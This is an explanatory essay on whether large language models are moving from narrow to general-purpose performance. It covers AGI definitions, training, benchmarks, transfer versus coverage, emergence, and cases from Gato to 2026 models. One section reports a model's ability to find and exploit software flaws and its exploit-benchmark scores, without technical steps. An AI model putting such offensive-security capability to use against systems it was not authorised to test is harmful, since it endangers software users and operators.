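# Capability jumps in large language models and the claim that narrow AI systems are approaching general-purpose performance

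## What narrow AI, general AI and a capability jump are

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. These models now solve mathematics problems, write software, operate computers and make progress in games that nobody has explained to them, and a new release sometimes does far better than the last. Most earlier AI systems did one job each. People disagree about whether language models still belong with those single-purpose systems, and much of the disagreement is about what an AI system must do to count as "general".

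In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived, because the models were "better than most humans at most tasks", though not better than every human at every task. The neurologist and science writer Steven Novella (2024), in *Have We Achieved General AI*, found the claim somewhat reasonable by that standard but rejected the standard. He argued that language models rework the patterns in what people have produced and break when pushed past their limits, as older narrow systems did. He suggested calling them "a multi-purpose ANI" (artificial narrow intelligence). He also allowed an alternative that would make Kazemi's claim true without any change in the models, which was to use "AGI" for what language models already are and find a new term for human-level understanding.

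Novella was writing about o1, which later models have long since overtaken, but the vagueness remains. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

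### Breadth and depth

Artificial narrow intelligence is AI that performs one task or a few related ones competently, and sometimes superbly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which could not return a legal chess move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera, and the best chess program, which could not navigate to city hall. Artificial general intelligence is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though writers set the threshold differently.

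Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, distinguish a weaker and a stronger sense of "general". In the weaker sense, a general system is one that is not narrow. It handles several kinds of information and varied tasks, and an ape would presumably qualify. In the stronger sense, a general system does what a normal human does on ordinary cognitive tasks. A long list of things that a language model can do is good evidence that the model is not narrow, but much poorer evidence of human-level ability, because the list leaves out what the model cannot do.

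Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), define depth as how well a system does a task compared with humans, and breadth as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. Breadth therefore depends on the target. Suppose a model beats the average clerk at ninety out of a hundred kinds of office task, but beats the best clerk at only five. It is broad if the target is to beat the average clerk, and narrow if the target is to beat the best one. The Go program AlphaGo is the usual example of depth without breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues classify it as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

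According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme treats generality as all-or-nothing, and they propose five levels instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, arguing that there are very many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them all. If one formula puts a system at intelligence level 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. If they are right, the claim that a system is "approaching general-purpose performance" can be meaningful only if the speaker names the tasks and the level.

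"General-purpose" is also a weaker description than "generally intelligent". A system is general-purpose if people can use it for many tasks. Calling it generally intelligent makes a claim about how it would handle tasks nobody had prepared it for. The EU's AI Act uses the weaker notion. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, it defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside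 the definition even above that threshold. The definition does not depend on how a model acquired its range of abilities, so a model trained on every task separately would qualify.

### How developers build and test a language model

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they collect an enormous body of text, show the network a stretch of it, and have it assign a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the network's numbers to lower the penalty, and this repeats through the whole collection. Developers have no particular task in mind at this stage. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in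 *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that developers doing pretraining never had to think about which data to use, because they used everything.

After pretraining, a network only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by collecting examples of requests with good responses and training it further to predict that text in the same way. An example can be long, such as the full record of a successful software fix.

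Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after that. The model attempts a problem, perhaps taking many thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. In the simple form that Sutskever described to Patel, the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution, and the solution's score is then used as the training signal for every step that led to it. Developers rely largely on RL to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

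RL needs tasks that come with a means of grading, which engineers call environments. One example is a broken program together with the tests that a repaired version has to pass. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how startups build environments across a range of domains and sell them to AI developers, who use them for RL or to produce model solutions for fine-tuning. Sutskever suspects that when developers decide which environments to build, they take their ideas, without quite meaning to, from the tests on which they want the next release to look good.

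Those tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives a question based on a widely used mathematics benchmark. Without a remark that some researchers added, the question is roughly this: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, so how many does he have? The answer is 190, and a model's score is the share of such questions it answers correctly.

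A model's test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains during the test and which tools it has. For example, according to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, when ARC Prize tested it with its own standard harness. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%.

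A capability jump is a rise in measured performance between successive models that is larger than the earlier trend predicts. Measured performance can rise even when the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who tested one release with the plain harness and the next with the other could report a rise of 37 points between two identical models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse, and that someone who gets six questions right out of ten is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. A rise from 90% to 99% looks slightly smaller on a chart than a rise from 50% to 60%, but it removes nine tenths of a model's errors rather than a fifth.

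### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Even a jump that remains after these checks shows only that a model has become better at the tasks in the test. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this kind of skill is the wrong thing to measure when assessing general intelligence. People have to learn chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer a general ability to learn that they could have applied to something else. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in a different way. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, within a stated range of tasks and taking into account how much they differ from anything it has met before.

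On this view, a developer can increase a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations together with the right action for each. When a new situation comes up, the table finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough examples it will play any video game well, since a game can supply unlimited examples. But its ability to handle new situations depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which more examples don't change. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

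Chollet argues that a question can be new to the model and still be a poor test, because the developers may have anticipated that type of question and prepared the model for it. He therefore asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not help if the whole list is public beforehand.

Sutskever made much the same point to Patel with a story about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career later, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

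There are objections to putting so much weight on the distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it. Skill that a developer obtains through training data or built-in knowledge is still skill, and Chollet grants that it is the right measure for anyone who only wants the task done. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions of AGI by performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, but that a definition by skill acquisition, tied to one class of abstract puzzle, may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The comparison with a lookup table may also fit language models poorly. In 2019, Chollet left open the possibility that methods descended from deep learning might generalise more strongly than the systems he knew. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) treats it as settled that large language models perform tasks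 no one trained them on, from an instruction alone or from a few examples in the prompt. It is hard to know which tasks those are, because the training text includes a large part of what people have put online.

### Transfer and coverage

The two explanations for why one model does well at so many things are transfer and coverage. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on kinds of tasks it was not trained on. Coverage is the extent to which training already included the tested tasks or closely related ones. Contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the training data, is the most extreme form of coverage.

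Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so a table in which a new model leads on nineteen benchmarks, like the one Google published with Gemini 3, does not help distinguish them.

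Coverage would not mean that progress is about to stop. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how much developers can train for. But developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, and the gains would last only as long as they kept investing.

Both explanations can be partly true. Pretraining might give a model abilities that carry over widely, while RL adds skills that work only on the kinds of tasks developers trained it on. The line between the two explanations is also blurred. shash42's *Does "generalization" generalize?* argues against treating "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data, as a yes-or-no matter, and observes that models can handle many new requests, particularly ones that combine familiar material. For example, a model that learned programming from one set of texts and tax rules from another might write a tax program. Whether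 this is transfer or coverage depends on whether tax programs count as a separate kind of task or as a combination of material the model has already learned. If everything a model could assemble from its training data counts as covered, no success could be evidence against the coverage explanation, so it is testable only when its defenders say in advance where models will fail.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts when it does most of the work.

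| Test | Transfer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten questions | Scores hold, even when the change alters what the solver has to do | Scores hold under light rewording and fall as the questions move away from familiar types |
| Training on one domain only | Scores rise in other domains too | Gains stay in that domain and its near neighbours |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Models pick them up from a few examples or attempts | Models do badly until developers train them on something similar |
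| Real work | Performance keeps pace with benchmark scores | Performance lags wherever the work differs from the training tasks |

Some of these tests are more informative than others. A reworded question usually still belongs to a type the model was trained on, so a steady score is consistent with either explanation and only a fall is informative. The Yale Review reports that in 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to questions like the one about Oliver, for instance that five of the kiwis were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. That result applies to the models of that time. Unfamiliar tasks would be the most direct test, but Epoch AI concedes that outsiders do not know what was in the models' training data and so cannot be sure which tasks are unfamiliar. A lag in real work has other possible causes, such as the model not being given the background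 a human colleague would have. Training on a single domain comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the experimenter chooses the training material. Even then, a gain in another domain may only mean that the extra training drew out what the model had already learned in pretraining.

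## Recorded cases of one system becoming competent at many tasks

Arguments about generality usually start with a list of tasks that one system turned out to be able to do. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of those tasks were already part of the system's training.

### Watson, AlphaGo and Gato

IBM built Watson to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which it won in February 2011. The computer scientist Andrew Ng recalls in *AGI Progress Report* that IBM had promoted it beforehand as a system for "all sorts of applications in the world". Google DeepMind wrote that the creative moments of AlphaGo, its 2015 Go program, gave the company confidence that AI could multiply human ingenuity. Neither system could do the other's task. Ng thinks that both companies advanced AI, and that some people overestimated the technology.

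*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on hundreds of tasks in much the same way as a language model. The researchers converted words, image patches, the forces on a robot's joints and video game button presses into one long sequence of numbered symbols. The network, which had 1.2 billion parameters, then learned to predict the next word or action. The actions came from recordings of specialist programs, most of which had learned a single game or robot task by reinforcement learning, so Gato learned to imitate many experts. Because some tasks look alike at first, each test began with a recorded demonstration to show Gato which task to perform.

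Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score. It equalled or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human at 44, so at that size, training on many kinds of task reduced performance on Atari. In *Closer to AGI?*, an essay on the debate that Gato set off, Loukides (2022) judged Gato generally inferior to single-function models. He also asked how many abilities would add up to general intelligence, and whether anyone could list them.

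Gato's success on 604 chosen tasks is weak evidence that it could learn others, so Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of training. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. Instead, they fine-tuned a smaller version on a limited number of examples of each task and compared different kinds of pretraining. Pretraining on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a moving cart and for a simulated assembly task, and pretraining on the same family of tasks came second. Pretraining on only text and images didn't help with the cart task and worsened performance on the assembly task. For collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, pretraining on data from the same family was enough to get close to the maximum score. For the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining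 seemed to do better than the others, perhaps because the game's images look so unlike the rest of the data.

Gato did better in a trial on a real robot arm. Every stacking example in its pretraining showed a red block going onto a blue one. The team spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of blue onto green, then fine-tuned Gato on those and some simulated ones. It then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on the new task from scratch. This is transfer, but only between block-stacking tasks. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) describes a later system of the same general type and says that no work on such agents was known to have demonstrated generalisation from one domain to another. Gato's result with the cart looks like a small exception, though it required fine-tuning.

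### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Three years before Gato, OpenAI had taken a different approach to building one system for many tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described the systems of their day as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and doubted that anyone could keep building a labelled dataset for every task. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input, while a system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). The researchers' idea was that ordinary language can supply both the task and the input. A request to translate a sentence is itself text, and a translation is a likely continuation of it.

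OpenAI trained GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in about 8 million web pages, then tested it on other tasks with no further training. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that it scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. On questions about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, equalling or beating three of four comparison systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. It remained well behind specialised systems at translation and summarising. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose with network size, from 46% for the smallest network OpenAI trained, which had 117 million parameters, to 63% for the largest.

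OpenAI had not set out to teach GPT-2 to translate, but the web pages it was trained on contained translations. Radford and colleagues give examples, including a speaker who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". With GPT-2, a developer no longer had to choose the tasks in advance.

GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Users could put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word for the model to translate. It often continued the pattern correctly, even though its weights did not change as it processed the examples. On many tasks it still did much worse than models fine-tuned for them, as Wiedemer, Li and colleagues point out in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*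 (2025).

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and his team at Microsoft Research tested GPT-4 on dozens of challenges and published the results as *Sparks of artificial general intelligence*. Eisenstein's Nature feature, *A test of artificial intelligence*, describes the best known challenge. The researchers had GPT-4 write code that drew a unicorn, then altered the code heavily, removed the horn and asked the model to restore it. GPT-4 succeeded, which required working out which shapes made up the head and where a horn should go. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning, though his team also listed failures, and GPT-4 could not solve a Sudoku. Another researcher, Konstantine Arkoudas, gave GPT-4 21 problems of his own and concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

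Two competent researchers each chose their own problems to test GPT-4 and came to opposite conclusions. Current models are far better than GPT-4 at nearly everything in both sets.

### A video model that solves mazes

Something similar has happened with Google's Veo 3, a model trained to generate and continue video. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave it a still image as the first frame and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting eight-second clip solved a visual problem. For a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle.

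Researchers tried Google's video model Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each, and judged the clips themselves. They then measured seven tasks more carefully. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. When asked to pick out the animals in a picture and line them up, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did no better than chance. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. It could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but did worse than guessing when the change was a reflection or a rotation.

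The service that runs Veo 3 uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it, so the language model may have produced some of the solutions. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudokus. When they gave a language model alone the images from a few of the main tasks, including the mazes, it could not solve them reliably.

Wiedemer and colleagues say that nobody trained Veo 3 for these tasks, but its training videos may have included examples of them, much as GPT-2's training text may have included examples of translation. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), and Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this may be because many green-screen videos are in circulation. If so, the model was drawing on something close to the task itself. Videos of people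 solving mazes are not rare either.

### The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from general release because it could break into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, nearly all without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

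The same announcement attributes these abilities to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls them "a direct result of that broader capability", on the grounds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its weaknesses. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Neither of Anthropic's pages makes that claim. Even if it is true, it would apply only to the tasks Anthropic chose for training, and the model could still have learned about security from the public web, which contains decades of writing about software flaws and how to exploit them. The most natural reading is that training in programming made the model able to use what it had already learned about security. That would still be transfer, because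 the extra training did not target security, but the two fields are closely related.

Better measurements followed in May, when *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview was able to run code of its choice with 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so with any of them under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in various programs, it succeeded 157 times in two-hour attempts, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

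Those flaws were old enough to have appeared in the models' training data, so Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on twelve attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All twelve became public after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to reproduce all of them within eight attempts each. This makes it unlikely that the model was recalling answers. It is weaker evidence that the training data contained no similar attacks, because a new attack on a smart contract can closely resemble an old one.

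The UK's AI Security Institute called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judges the advance in exploiting flaws to be clear and large, but the advance in finding them to be much less certain. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to use them in the search.

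### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It says the model is the product of work on pretraining, RL and alignment, along with targeted training for professional environments. So OpenAI credits part of the model's range to training on that kind of work. The table shows some of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* next to those of its previous leading model.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
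|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Coding | DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Security | ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| Security | SRE-Bench, working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Science | GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
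| Science | LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The gains are broad but very uneven, even within a field. Astra nearly tripled its predecessor's score on one science test but gained less than half a point on another, where a score of 60% left plenty of room to improve. Anthropic's models made a similar leap on Terminal-Bench Science, from 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1. One explanation is that both companies had begun to train on that sort of work. Another is that the tasks have many steps, so a model that becomes modestly more reliable at each step finishes many more tasks. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The strangest leap in OpenAI's results is in transcribing printed string quartets, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1.

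Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, notes that the model appeared to beat Anthropic's Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. OpenAI ran most of these tests itself and reports each model's best score at any level of effort. On an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, however, GPT‑6 Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, so that index alone showed no jump.

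Because Astra's training data might have included ExploitBench's older flaws, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, though familiarity may not explain the whole drop, because some of the newer flaws may not allow a full attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more useful comparison, scored 5.5% on the second version, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps, so Astra's advantage was at least as great on the recent flaws as on the old ones.

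OpenAI also reported two new results about prime numbers. For over a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes had been that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The second result improves a bound on unusually large gaps, in a term that nobody had managed to change for more than 80 years.

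### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude had "far outpaced" him towards the end.

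Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, not GPT-6 Astra. In December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

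No single system is on record as having achieved all of these feats along with Astra's scores and Mythos Preview's attacks. They are the work of different models from two companies, and the public cannot use some of those models. In the Navier–Stokes case, thousands of copies worked together. People were also involved. Alpöge steered Claude, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

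Unlike any benchmark result, the proofs cannot be due to contamination, because no solution existed beforehand. They are also much harder to explain as recombination of familiar patterns than a unicorn's horn is, unless "recombination" also covers what mathematicians do. They show depth in mathematics, which suits RL because a computer can check the work, but they are not evidence that the same model could run a shop.

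### How far a single case goes

One success is enough to show that a system can do something. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 has an ability, and only a rate close to one as a sign that it solves the task reliably. Failures are weaker evidence, because they can depend on how the request is worded. Rewording the request to complete a symmetrical pattern changed Veo 3's success rate on a single attempt by 40 percentage points for simple shapes and 64 for random patterns, so a test using only the worst wording would have badly underestimated the model.

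Case reports are poor evidence of how typical a success is, since people publish the striking ones. Anthropic's announcement led with the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Epoch AI reports that when the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had Mythos Preview examine their code, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Both accounts can be accurate, and to learn which result is closer to typical, someone would have to choose the programs before knowing what the model would find in them.

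Outsiders also usually can't tell what text a model was trained on. Radford and colleagues could search GPT-2's training text, and found that it included *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in a reading test they were using, so they reported results on a different set of questions. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-4. Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that the "Sparks" experiments were not reproducible, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models of similar design on text they have selected themselves, leaving out anything that would give away the test, but these models are far weaker than the ones people are arguing about.

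## Whether overall progress has jumped or followed a trend

People heard about Mythos Preview's attacks and the proofs of 2026 because they were striking. To find out whether models in general have improved suddenly, researchers have to measure many models the same way, including unremarkable ones. They first compared models of different sizes and later placed successive releases on a common scale.

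### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at about 10^23.

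If abilities do arrive this way, one model's failure at a task is weak evidence that the next model will fail too. In one test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

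Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. If a grader gives credit only when a long answer is exactly right, a model can improve gradually for a long time before its score rises. For six of the tasks, they also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, and it rose even among small models whose scores had not improved. But they noted that scores also rose suddenly on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

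Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of scoring method could explain nearly all of the apparent jumps. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and a correct answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes much more evenly as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

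| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected errors, but the model still fails about nine times out of ten. Raising it again to 0.95 increases the score from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but assuming independence gives curves of the same shape as the published ones.

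"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same outputs were scored by wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than suddenly. The paper also used more test questions, since a hundred questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

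"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that grading methods can also make progress on classification tasks look sudden. A multiple-choice grader gives full marks only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so on a question with two options, a shift from 49% to 51% changes the mark from 0 to 1. When LaMDA was scored on the probabilities it assigned, its emergent abilities on those tasks disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact matching. That figure would be weaker evidence that grading causes the jumps if most of the tasks used one of those two methods anyway.

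Later researchers found sudden changes that do not depend on harsh scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes how models performed on two large sets of exam questions at successive points in their training. Performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss, the average penalty for mispredicting text, fell below a certain level. This was true of both accuracy and the probability assigned to the right answer, a continuous measure that should have removed the effect if harsh scoring had caused it.

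*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even under a continuous measure. So otherwise identical models can end up on either side of a jump by chance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training that appear at the same moment in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary.

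A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues' test has become a standard check, and some of Wei and colleagues' abrupt changes are real. Even when the check removes a jump, users may still experience one. A program with one wrong character may not run, so exact match is the score that matters to someone who needs working programs.

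### One scale for many benchmarks

Comparing releases over several years is also difficult because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for a successor to do better. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both have scored about zero on that tier. No single test covers the whole period, so researchers have to combine several.

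Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a formula borrowed from the statistics of exams:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above scores 88%.

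Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by having a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The formula does not use release dates or training computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The units are arbitrary, because doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty gives identical predictions. Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

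Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high. That was more than the trend among earlier reasoning models predicted, though they caution that it is "just one data point". Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so scores can change. Astra's score was 166 when Lee broke it down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra performed like a model with an overall score of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

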